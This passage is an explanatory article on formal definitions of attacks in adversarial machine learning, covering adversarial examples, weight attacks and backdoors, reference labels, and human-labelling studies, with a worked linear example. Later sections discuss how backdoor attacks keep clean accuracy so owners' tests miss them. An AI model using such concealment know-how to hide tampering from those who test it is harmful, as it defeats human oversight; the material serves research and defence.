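# Formal conditions that define attacks in adversarial machine learning

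## Attacks on machine learning models and the three conditions

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier might label a photograph "stop sign" or "speed limit", or an email "spam" or "not spam". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines classification as predicting which of a set of discrete categories an input belongs to (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

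A model labels an input using its weights, the stored numbers with which it combines the parts of the input into a score. A large image classifier has millions of weights. A training algorithm sets them by going through many correctly labeled inputs and gradually adjusting the weights until the model's labels mostly match the correct ones. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model is used to label new inputs, a phase called inference.

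Classifiers make mistakes at inference even without an attacker. The training data may have contained too few muddy stop signs, or the model may be too simple for its task. But people can also cause mistakes on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that led models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and people whose glasses made a security system misidentify them. A muddy stop sign and an altered one can both be classified as a speed limit sign, so the error alone doesn't show whether someone caused it deliberately. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy from the field, so anyone who reports an attack has to show more than a wrong answer, and a definition of "attack" specifies what else they must show.

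Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, start from this problem. They compare a target rule, which sorts inputs into two classes and defines the correct labels, with a model meant to match it. A change to an input counts as a consistent attack if it stays within an allowed size, flips the model's label and leaves the target's score unchanged. These conditions alone would also admit a change that corrects a wrong answer. One of the paper's error measures rules this out by counting an input only if the model labels it correctly before the change and wrongly after it. That measure excludes the muddy stop sign, because the model had mislabeled it from the start.

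### Definition 1 and its notation

Vilucchio and colleagues consider only altered inputs. An attacker may also tamper with the training data or the finished model, and researchers long defined each case separately. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a single definition for all of them. The survey was revised in January 2024, and its project site, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists a 2025 journal version. A companion survey, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), builds on the same definition and sorts defences by the stage at which they act.

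The notation uses two subscripts, 0 for benign and ε for adversarial. In most of the literature, ε standing alone instead means the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that a definition allows. A benign sample x0 is an input that the attacker has not altered, and y0 is its correct label. An adversarial sample xε is an input that the attacker has altered or made, and yε is the label the attacker wants for it. The benign model has weights w0, which come from normal training on unaltered data. The adversarial model has weights wε, which come from either altering a benign model or training on data that an attacker altered. The subscript on f gives the model's weights, so f_w0(x0) is the benign model's output for a benign sample.

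Definition 1 then names three conditions.

| Condition | Arguments | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stealthiness, S | x0, xε; w0, wε | The change from benign to adversarial samples, or from benign to adversarial weights, is hard to notice |
| Benign consistency, C | x0, y0; w0, wε | On benign samples, the model's predictions agree with the human answer |
| Adversarial inconsistency, I | xε, yε; w0, wε | On adversarial samples, the model's predictions disagree with the human answer |

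Wu and colleagues use the three conditions to define the research field rather than a single attack. They describe the field as the study of an "adversarial phenomenon", meaning predictions that are inconsistent with those of humans. The conditions define a particular attack once someone specifies the arguments listed in the table. Stealthiness compares benign things with adversarial things and involves no labels. Benign consistency involves only benign samples, and adversarial inconsistency only adversarial samples. Both sets of weights appear in every condition because Wu and colleagues leave open whether the model that has to answer correctly, or the model that errs, is the benign or the adversarial one. The model that errs is the benign one when an untouched model is shown a doctored photograph, and the adversarial one when the model has a hidden defect.

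Not every published definition includes all three conditions. The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample that causes a model to misclassify or misbehave at deployment time, with no mention of stealth. The body of the report adds that such samples resemble the original, for instance by some measure of distance, and are often imperceptible to humans. "Often" is weaker than Wu and colleagues' wording. A conspicuous sticker that makes a model misread a road sign would meet the glossary's definition but fail Definition 1 under any measure of stealthiness that counts the sticker as noticeable.

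The conditions also cover only attacks that aim at wrong predictions. Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' objectives into availability breakdown (other users cannot get timely answers), integrity violation (the model produces the predictions the attacker wants) and privacy compromise (restricted information leaks). Definition 1 fits integrity violations. Somebody who queries a hospital's model to find out whether a patient's record was in its training data may receive a correct answer to every query, in which case there is no inconsistency. This is still a serious attack in the ordinary sense of the word, but it needs a different definition.

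### The general formula

Wu and colleagues join the three conditions in one expression. The attacker looks for the samples xε and the weights wε that

minimise S(x0, xε; w0, wε) + C(x0, y0; w0, wε) + I(xε, yε; w0, wε).

S, C and I are conditions in Definition 1 but numbers in the formula, where smaller values are better for the attacker. S is typically a distance that is zero if the attacker changes nothing and increases with the size of the change. C and I are losses, which measure how far a model's answer is from a given label. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. It is about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

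The formula minimises the third term, "adversarial inconsistency", although the name suggests that an attacker would want it to be large. Wu and colleagues compute the loss in I against the attacker's label, yε, rather than the correct one. In the stop sign example, where yε is "speed limit", a low I means that the model answers "speed limit", and the inconsistency is between that answer and what a person would say. I therefore measures an error only if yε differs from the correct answer for xε. The formula does not enforce this condition, so whoever applies it has to ensure that it holds.

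Other papers state the same aim the other way round. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the attacker maximises the loss against the true label, minus a penalty for features that no longer match those of the original input. The direction makes little difference for a classifier with two labels, but it matters with a thousand, because any wrong answer raises the loss against the true label, while only one answer brings I close to zero. The penalty is written as C in that paper but has the same function as S in Wu and colleagues' formula. Readers comparing formulas from different papers should therefore check which label the loss uses before looking at the sign in front of it.

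Dropping each term in turn shows why the attacker needs all three. Without S, the attacker could replace the photograph of the stop sign with one of a real speed limit sign. The model would correctly output "speed limit" and I would be low, but this would not be an attack. Without C, an attacker with access to the weights could make the model output "speed limit" for every input, but the owner would discover this sabotage within minutes. Without I, the attacker's best option is to do nothing, which leaves S at zero and the model's accuracy unchanged.

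The general formula does not weight its three terms. Because the terms have no common unit, changing the scale of one can change which altered input has the lowest sum. Suppose an attacker compares two altered photographs, and C is zero for both. Photograph A differs from the original by 0.1, with pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and the model still gives the correct label, so I is 2.0 and the sum is 2.1. Photograph B differs by 0.5 and gets the attacker's label, so I is 0.1 and the sum is 0.6, which is lower. On the scale from 0 to 255 that image files commonly use, the same pixels give distances of 25.5 and 127.5 and sums of 27.5 and 127.6. Photograph A now has the lower sum, even though it does not fool the model.

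Wu and colleagues treat the formula as a template. In their later formulas for particular attacks, they put adjustable factors, written λ, in front of the consistency and inconsistency terms. The attacker in *Provable Adversarial Detection* also has such a factor, which balances misclassification against stealth. The larger the λ on I, the more willing the attacker is to make a visible change rather than fail.

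A condition can also be a hard limit instead of a weighted term, so that gains in other terms can't offset a violation. For weight attacks and altered inputs, Wu and colleagues usually set such a limit for one part of benign consistency, the requirement that the benign model label the benign sample correctly. The term is zero if it does and infinite if it does not, so a sample that the benign model already mislabels can't be the starting point for an attack. Vilucchio and colleagues, who take a quite different approach, build the same safeguard against counting ordinary errors into their measure.

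An author can also turn either of the other conditions into a hard limit, and the choice determines what a reported result guarantees. One common arrangement caps the size of the change at the perturbation budget and then makes I as low as possible. Every result respects the cap, but some leave the model's answer correct. Another arrangement requires the wrong answer and then looks for the smallest change that produces it. Every result is then an error, but the change may be large enough for anyone to see. A weighted sum guarantees neither a small change nor a wrong answer, even if an attacker minimises it perfectly. The formula therefore describes what an attacker searches for, but deciding whether a given sample or model counts as an attack requires a separate threshold for each condition.

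### When the attacker acts

The formula has two unknowns, xε and wε, and few attackers control both. Which of them an attacker can control depends on when the attacker interferes. Wu and colleagues divide the life of a machine learning system into five stages.

In the pre-training stage, attacks act on the training data before the algorithm starts. The training stage covers the loss, the algorithm and the running of the procedure. Attackers can interfere at this stage when a user hands training over to an outside platform or downloads a finished model from an unverified source. In the post-training stage, the attacker directly changes the parameters of a benign model. In the deployment stage, the weights are stored as binary digits in the memory of a phone or a server, and the attacker changes them there. In the inference stage, the model receives inputs and outputs labels.

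Wu and colleagues assign three families of attack to these stages: backdoor attacks to pre-training, training and inference; weight attacks to post-training, deployment and inference; and adversarial examples to inference alone. All three include inference because a poisoned data set or an altered weight has no visible effect by itself. The wrong prediction, which the term I measures, appears only when someone gives the model an input.

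Sources use "deployment" and "pre-training" differently. Vassilev and colleagues use only two stages, training and deployment, and their deployment stage includes what Wu and colleagues call inference. They also use "pre-training" in the sense now usual for large language models, to mean the part of training in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of unlabelled data. In the five-stage scheme, it means the time before any training begins, so the term "pre-training attack" is ambiguous.

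### A running example

A model small enough to check by hand makes the conditions easier to compare. Its input consists of three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, and its answer is

f(x) = sign(x1 + x2 + 0·x3 + b), with b = 0.

The sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and these are the two labels. The weights w0 are the factors 1, 1 and 0 and the constant b, which shifts every score by the same amount. The correct label follows a simpler rule, sign(x1), which doesn't depend on the other two numbers. The test data are five benign samples.

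| Benign sample x0 | Correct label y0 | Model's score | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| (2, 1, 0) | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| (−2, −1, 0) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | +1 | 0.4 | +1 |

The model labels all five samples correctly, so its clean accuracy, the share of benign test samples it labels correctly, is 100%. But it uses the wrong rule, adding x1 and x2 when the correct label depends only on x1. Both rules give the same labels on these samples because x2 always has the same sign as x1. They give different labels when x2 has the opposite sign and is larger in size. For the input (1, −2, 0), the correct label is +1 but the model's score is −1, which is an ordinary error that needs no attacker. The third number is zero in all five samples and its weight is also zero, so the samples don't show how the model would behave if either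 zero changed. The last sample has a score of only 0.4, much closer to the point where the label flips than the other four.

This example is a small version of the setup that Vilucchio and colleagues analyse, with a linear target and a linear model whose weights are slightly misaligned with the target's. Because the true rule is known, one can work out both the model's answer and the correct one for any altered input or weight. Real classifiers are larger and nonlinear, and nobody can write down the true rule for them in one line.

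When writing a definition or checking a claim against one, it helps to start with the error, by stating which answer from which model would be wrong and by whose standard. The same standard then determines what must keep working. The next step is to state what must go unnoticed and the measure that decides whether it has. The attacker's limits follow, including what the attacker knows and has access to, because the same altered input may be hard for an outsider to produce but trivial for the engineer who trained the model. The test of the claim comes last, because almost any result can count as a success until the other choices are fixed.

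## When a prediction counts as an adversarial error

A prediction is wrong relative to a reference label. Definition 1 uses the human label as the reference, but people can label either the original input or the altered one, and the two labels may differ. A definition also has to say which wrong predictions count and which model has to make them. These two choices are simpler, so they come first.

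### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any incorrect label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label that the attacker chose, yε. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign to make a model label it "speed limit", but the model labels it "yield". The attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

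Wu and colleagues' verbal description of adversarial examples allows both forms, since the model's label for the altered input must either differ from y0 or equal yε. Their formula contains only the targeted form, because it measures the loss against yε. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), which concerns a standard method of finding adversarial examples, uses the untargeted form, in which any incorrect label counts.

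With two labels, the targeted and untargeted forms are equivalent. With more than two, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, as long as yε isn't the correct answer, but an untargeted success isn't always a targeted one. A report of untargeted successes therefore doesn't show that the attacker could control the model's answer.

### Which model has to err

Wu and colleagues split adversarial inconsistency into two losses:

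I_A = L(f_wε(xε), yε) and I_B = L(f_w0(xε), yε).

The error is evaluated on the adversarial model for backdoor and weight attacks (I_A) and on the benign model for adversarial examples (I_B).

In the running example, suppose an attacker changes the weight of x3 from 0 to −3. The input (1, 1, 1) has the correct label +1. The benign model gives it a score of 2 and the label +1, while the altered model gives it a score of −1 and the label −1. If the attacker wanted −1, the attack succeeds under I_A but not under I_B. Both models wrongly label the input (1, −2, 1) as −1, so the altered weight isn't needed to explain that error. Somebody who claims that tampering caused an error should therefore also run the same input through a benign model.

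In a weight attack, the attacker may change the model's answer without changing the input, so the correct label stays the same. If the attacker alters the input, the correct label may change, so it matters whether the reference label belongs to the original input or the altered one.

### Three reference labels

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three different comparisons in the literature for deciding when a prediction counts as an adversarial error. In the table, f(x) is the label given by the model that must make the error, and c(x) is the correct label for x.

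| Definition | Condition for an error | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(xε) ≠ f(x0) | The model's own answer to the original |
| Corrupted instance | f(xε) ≠ c(x0) | The correct label of the original |
| Error region | f(xε) ≠ c(xε) | The correct label of the altered input |

The term "corrupted instance" comes from work in which a classifier sees only a corrupted version of an input and has to predict the original's label. The "error region" is the set of inputs that the model labels incorrectly, and the attacker tries to push an input into it.

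The three definitions are equivalent when two assumptions both hold. The first, initial correctness, is that the model labels the original input correctly, so f(x0) = c(x0). Prediction change and corrupted instance then compare the model's new prediction with the same label. The second, truth proximity, is that no allowed change alters the correct label, so c(xε) = c(x0) for every xε within the budget. Corrupted instance and error region then compare the prediction with the same label. If only one assumption holds, one definition can still give a different result from the other two.

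The running example shows how. The correct label is the sign of x1, and the model uses the sign of x1 + x2.

| Original | Altered input | Model's label, before and after | Correct label, before and after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | (0.05, −0.15, 0) | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | (−0.05, −0.25, 0) | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | yes | yes | no |
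| (0.1, −0.3, 0) | (0.25, −0.15, 0) | −1, +1 | +1, +1 | yes | no | no |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | (−0.05, 0.45, 0) | +1, +1 | +1, −1 | no | no | yes |

If the attacker lowers x1 and x2 of the sample (0.3, 0.1, 0) by 0.25, the score falls from 0.4 to −0.1 and the model's label flips. Since x1 is still positive, the new label counts as an error under all three definitions. Lowering both numbers by 0.35 also flips the model's label, but x1 is now negative, so −1 is the correct label and truth proximity fails. Prediction change and corrupted instance still count an error, although the model labels the changed input correctly.

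In the third row, initial correctness fails instead, because the model mislabels (0.1, −0.3, 0). Raising x1 and x2 by 0.15 each corrects the prediction, and under prediction change this correction counts as an attack. In the last row, the attacker lowers x1 by 0.35 and raises x2 by the same amount. This changes the correct label while the model's prediction stays the same, and only the error-region comparison detects it.

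A small enough budget removes these differences. In all five test samples, x1 is at least 0.3 from zero, so truth proximity holds for all of them if each number can change only by less than 0.3. The model also labels all five correctly, so the three definitions would give the same results with a cap of 0.25.

Wu and colleagues use two different comparisons. Definition 1 compares the model with humans on the adversarial sample, which is the error-region comparison. But their explanation of the formulas says that yε is inconsistent with y0, the label of the original, which is the corrupted-instance comparison. For adversarial examples, their hard requirement that the benign model label the benign sample correctly ensures initial correctness but not truth proximity.

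Some papers combine conditions. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* mentions a stronger definition that requires an error under both the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires that the correct label stay the same and that the classifier mislabel the altered input. These two combined definitions are equivalent when there are only two labels, but they can differ when there are more. For example, if an alteration turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog and the model labels it "ship", the label is wrong for both pictures, but the correct label has changed, so the error meets only the first definition.

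Neither combination excludes ordinary errors. If the classifier already mislabels the original, a change of zero counts as adversarial, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* notes. Excluding these errors takes a separate requirement that the classifier label the original correctly. The measure that Vilucchio and colleagues use includes this requirement. *Stop Walking in Circles!* does too, on the grounds that an adversarial example is only meaningful if the model classified the original correctly.

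### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a task with a known true rule. An input is a string of n bits, and its correct label is "true" if every bit on a certain list (for example, bits 1, 5 and 8) is 1. Such a rule is called a monotone conjunction. The model is also a monotone conjunction, but its list may differ. The size of a change is the number of flipped bits, and a model's robustness is the average number of flips an attacker needs to produce an error, starting from a random string.

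Let |f| be the length of the model's list and |c| the length of the true one. Under prediction change, robustness is exactly |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|). About half the bits on the model's list are 0 in a random string, and the attacker has to flip all of them before the model answers "true". Under corrupted instance, robustness lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2. Under error region, it lies between min(|f|, |c|)/16 and min(|f|, |c|) + 1, unless the two lists are identical. In that case it is infinite, because the model has no errors for the attacker to reach.

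The difference was large in an experiment with 100-bit strings. The learning algorithm FIND-S starts with all 100 bits on its list and drops a bit when it is 0 in a training example labeled "true". If the true list has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million is "true". The training sets had 7,232 strings, so they almost never contained a "true" one, and the model kept all 100 bits. Its average error was still below 0.0001, because "false" was nearly always the right answer.

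Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, this model's robustness was about 50 flips. Under the error-region definition, it was about half the length of the true list, or 10 flips for a list of 20, because that many flips can make the correct label "true" while the model still outputs "false". An evaluator who used prediction change would overstate the model's robustness by a factor of five.

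The gap also depends on how the model was trained. A second algorithm learned lists of at most eight bits, so its list was never longer than the true one. Its robustness differed much less between definitions, and the three values were almost equal for true lists of 20 to 99 bits.

The paper also proves a bound for error-region attacks that holds for any classifier and any true rule, provided that all strings of n bits are equally likely. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the strings and n is large, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits in each string can raise the error rate to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips, or just over 1% of the string. Twice as many flips raise the error rate to 99%. Diochnos and colleagues also prove somewhat higher figures, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, that hold for every n.

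The proof counts the strings that lie within a given number of flips of the error region. For an error region of a given size, that count is smallest when the region is a Hamming ball, which contains every string within a certain number of flips of some centre, so this is the hardest case for the attacker. If the centre is the string of all zeros, the ball contains every string with at most a certain number of ones. The number of ones in a random string roughly follows a normal distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. A ball that contains 1% of all strings therefore has its boundary about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Half of all strings lie below the mean, and to bring all of them into the ball, the attacker must be able to make 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.17√n, flips.

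The bound applies only to the uniform distribution, and Diochnos and colleagues say that it doesn't cover images or voices. It shows that errors exist nearby, but not that an attacker could find them in a reasonable time. It also doesn't require truth proximity, so some of the errors it guarantees may be cases in which the flips changed the correct label but the model's prediction didn't change to match.

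### Do small changes preserve the label people give?

Nobody can write down the rule that gives every photograph its correct label, so truth proximity has to be tested by asking people to label altered images. Whether they notice the alteration is a separate question. For example, people can easily see a sticker on a stop sign and still call it a stop sign.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for cases like the last row of the table above, which they call invariance adversarial examples. In these cases, the correct label changes but the model's label doesn't. They altered images from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and limited how much each pixel's value could change on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labeled altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful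 if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original.

| Largest change to a pixel | Altered automatically | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits met this criterion. One author created the hand-made images by editing pixels within the limit until each digit looked like a different one.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, altering each pixel by up to 0.4 could not change its prediction from the correct original label. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which is its accuracy under the corrupted-instance definition. It agreed with people's labels for those altered digits only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and with their labels for the hand-made images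 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it concerned the original labels, and people no longer gave those labels to many of the altered digits.

Defences made this kind of error more common. A model that has learned to ignore all changes up to a certain size also ignores those that turn a 3 into a 5. When automatic alterations within a limit of 0.4 changed how people labelled a digit, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 51% of the time. A defended model called Binary-ABS agreed only 8% of the time, although it had scored 60% in standard tests with the same limit.

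Ordinary test data may not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues analyse a small model whose true rule is sign(x1), as in the running example. Its training data have been cleaned so that x2 nearly always has the same sign as x1. A classifier that uses only x2 scores almost perfectly against the original labels, even when an attacker can change every number by 0.99. But x1 is only 0.5 away from zero, so much smaller changes can reverse the correct label.

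A limit of 0.4 is very large, equal to 102 steps on the usual 255-step pixel scale. The standard budget for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, is 8 steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth proximity holds at that budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a model that correctly labeled 73.71% of 10,000 attacked test images, a record at the time. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labeled the remaining 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

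By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the model's apparent errors. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. In others, they could see no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly. This estimate is less well supported than the count of invalid images because it assumes that people would be right about all 7,371 images that the model labeled correctly, which nobody tested. Three members of the research team labeled the other 2,629 altered images. Their accuracy works out to about 64%, which the paper puts at 25% below their accuracy on the originals. They also mislabeled some of the originals, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors.

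The result may also depend on which model the attacker used. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compared changes computed from ordinary networks with those from "robustified" networks, which are trained to resist attacks. Small changes from ordinary networks barely affected which categories people reported. With changes from robustified networks, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original category at the largest budget mentioned. That budget was ten times the one used in training, but still well below the typical distance between two natural images. If this holds generally, truth proximity becomes less safe as the models under attack become more robust, and Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the most robust model of its kind.

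*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports that on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, successful attacks within the 8-step budget "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. This observation was informal and came without a rate.

In contrast, *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, reports that adversarial noise rarely changed the correct answer. Its developers added noise to 200 video and question pairs, and three people answered each question without knowing the official answer. By majority vote, the official answer was still correct in 99.5% of the pairs. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 result, because noise is probably less likely to change the answer to a multiple-choice question about a whole video than the label of a photograph 32 pixels wide. But a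 rate measured on one kind of input can't be assumed to hold for another.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that repairing truth proximity by measuring the size of a change differently is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given a distance under which inputs with the same correct label were always closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could label a new input correctly by finding its nearest labeled example. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) adds that a faint line drawing laid over a photograph is a small change with a meaning that people recognise, so a classifier that matched human vision ought to react to some small changes.

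### People as the source of the correct label

These studies all treat human answers as the truth, but people don't always agree, especially about altered digits. All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered MNIST digits. Another attack by Tramèr and colleagues could change a pixel by any amount, and it changed about 26 pixels per successful image. At least 70% of evaluators gave a new label to 55 of 100 digits altered this way, and at least 70% kept the original label for 34. Evaluators did not reach 70% agreement on the other 11.

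A definition needs a rule for images that people can't label. Tramèr and colleagues add a "garbage class" for them. If the error-region formula used this class as the reference label, every answer from the model for these images would be an error, because the model can only choose a digit. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring an invariance adversarial example to have a recognisable new label.

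Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured agreement among people on much stranger images. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two attack-resistant classifiers confidently choose different labels. Sixty participants chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. On pictures designed around a given classifier, that classifier matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority vote of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

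People are a much better reference than another model would be, but they aren't perfect. Across all the pictures, two participants agreed 81.3% of the time on average, even though they had only two labels to choose from. Seventeen other robust classifiers matched participants 67.3% of the time. One person's answer is too unreliable to serve as the correct label for pictures like these, so a definition should specify how many people must label an input, how many must agree, and how long they may look. Viewing time matters because, in earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, images made with ordinary networks fooled people only when their time was limited.

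The pictures in this study were also made from scratch, so there is no x0 and no earlier prediction. Only the error-region comparison can be applied to them, because prediction change and corrupted instance both require an x0.

### Choosing a definition

The main advantage of prediction change is that it needs no correct labels, so anyone with access to a model and some unlabeled photographs can test whether small changes flip the model's answers. It is also still a common way to describe success. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) summarizes earlier work by saying that an attack succeeds when the prediction changes. However, passing such a test doesn't show that a model is accurate. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that a network which always gives the same wrong answer would pass. Prediction change is therefore suitable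 for claims about stability, but it is suitable for claims about errors only if the author first removes inputs that the model already mislabels.

Wang and colleagues choose the corrupted-instance definition because they want to measure how often a model is wrong. They consider the error-region definition "typically not measurable" because altered inputs usually come without labels, whereas test sets contain labels for the originals. For some tasks, the original's label is also the right one in principle. If rain has smudged a postcode, the sorting machine should recover the digit that the sender wrote, even if the smudge now looks like a different digit. But if a classifier is supposed to describe the altered input itself, the corrupted-instance definition can count correct answers as errors, as it did with the images in which people saw the object the model predicted instead of the one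 named by the original label.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a wrong answer about the altered input. A perfect classifier can't be attacked under this definition, but it can look vulnerable under the other two merely because its prediction changes when the correct label changes. They accept that the correct label of an altered input is often unavailable, so they separate the definition from the method of estimating it. A researcher can then define errors by the error region and use one of the other comparisons as an approximation.

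This seems the best choice for most claims about classifiers, provided that somebody checks the approximation. Having people relabel the images from apparently successful attacks, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, removes cases in which the model classified the altered image correctly. It can't reveal the opposite mistake, in which the correct label changed but the model's prediction didn't, because an unchanged prediction isn't counted as a success. To find those cases, researchers have to alter images until people label them differently, then check the model's predictions.

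## Which normal behaviour an attack must leave intact

An attacker wants errors on adversarial samples but correct answers on benign ones. Wu and colleagues split benign consistency into two losses:

C_A = L(f_wε(x0), y0) and C_B = L(f_w0(x0), y0).

Both compare a model's answer for a benign sample with the correct label. C_A uses the adversarial model, and C_B uses the benign one.

### A precondition and a demand

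The attacker can't change anything in C_B, because w0, x0 and y0 are all fixed before the attack. For a given benign sample, C_B adds the same amount to the sum for every candidate change, so it has no effect on the attacker's search.

As a hard constraint, the requirement to leave normal behaviour intact only limits which samples an attack may start from. Wu and colleagues call it a default requirement for weight attacks and omit it from their later discussion.

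C_A contains wε, which the attacker can influence. In the running example, the attacker could give (0.3, 0.1, 0) the label −1 by setting the constant b to −10, but then every test sample would get that label. C_A penalises this, so the attacker has to find a more selective change.

How hard it is for an attacker to preserve a model's normal behaviour depends on the kind of access they have. If they poison the training data, the owner's training algorithm still lowers the loss on the unaltered examples, which does much to preserve the model's accuracy. An attacker who edits a finished model has to preserve its accuracy without that help.

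### Why accuracy has to hold

Owners usually test a model on clean data before they use it, and a sharp fall in accuracy would lead them to reject or investigate it. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, therefore describes two goals for the attacker. The model should perform well on clean samples, and it should produce the attacker's answer when an input contains the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor.

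*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that testing a model on clean data may reveal little about a backdoor. Backdoors changed clean accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.15 percentage points across all the models and poisoning rates tested. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the largest loss was 3.3 points, and in that case the backdoor still worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Merely mislabelling training examples visibly lowered ordinary performance. C_A is not useful to an attacker who aims to lower overall accuracy.

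Benign consistency and stealthiness both help an attacker avoid discovery, but stealthiness concerns the change to the model, while C_A concerns the answers the changed model gives. In the running example, multiplying all the weights by 10 changes them greatly, from (1, 1, 0) to (10, 10, 0), but every label stays the same because b is 0. Comparing the stored weights would reveal the change, but testing accuracy would not. Changing only b, from 0 to −0.5, is a much smaller edit, but it flips some labels.

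The two conditions overlap when a fall in accuracy would reveal the change. Some papers count preserved accuracy as stealth. For example, *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) infers "strong stealthiness" from a small difference in accuracy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model by attack success and preserved clean accuracy, and treats hiding from someone who inspects the parameters as a separate, further aim. This usage is better under Definition 1, because high clean accuracy is evidence for benign consistency but does not show whether the altered weights look normal.

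### True labels or the benign model's answers

C_A compares the adversarial model with the correct labels. For weight attacks, Wu and colleagues also include an optional term, R3(f_wε(x0), f_w0(x0)), which compares the adversarial model with the benign one on the same benign sample. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses only this kind of comparison, requiring the backdoored model to give the same result as an equivalent clean model on any clean input.

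The two standards differ on inputs that the benign model misclassifies. The correct label for (1, −2, 0) is +1, but the benign model outputs −1. If an altered model outputs +1, it does better under C_A and worse under R3. An owner who only has labeled test data would welcome the change, but comparing new outputs with a log of old ones would reveal that the model had been altered.

Two models with the same accuracy can still give different answers. If each is 92% accurate and they never err on the same inputs, they disagree on 16% of inputs. Reporting only the model's accuracy before and after an attack therefore doesn't show that the attack left its predictions unchanged.

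Checking R3 doesn't require correct labels, but a model that was bad before the attack and stays equally bad satisfies it. C_B rules out this case, because if the benign model labels a sample correctly and the adversarial model gives the same label, the adversarial model is also correct.

R3 is also difficult to apply because it requires a benign model. In a weight attack, the attacker starts from one, but if a model was trained on poisoned data from the start, its benign counterpart may never have existed. A researcher can train one on clean data, but two training runs can produce somewhat different models even without an attack. A definition that refers to an "equivalent clean model" should specify how to obtain it and how much disagreement between two clean models is normal.

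### Which benign samples to test

Suppose the attacker in the running example chooses b = −0.5 instead of −10. Every score falls by 0.5. The table shows the five original test samples and two more benign inputs.

| Benign sample | Correct label | Score before and after | Label before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | +1 | 2, 1.5 | +1, +1 |
| (2, 1, 0) | +1 | 3, 2.5 | +1, +1 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | −2, −2.5 | −1, −1 |
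| (−2, −1, 0) | −1 | −3, −3.5 | −1, −1 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | +1 | 0.4, −0.1 | +1, −1 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0) | +1 | 0.4, −0.1 | +1, −1 |
| (−0.1, 0.4, 0) | −1 | 0.3, −0.2 | +1, −1 |

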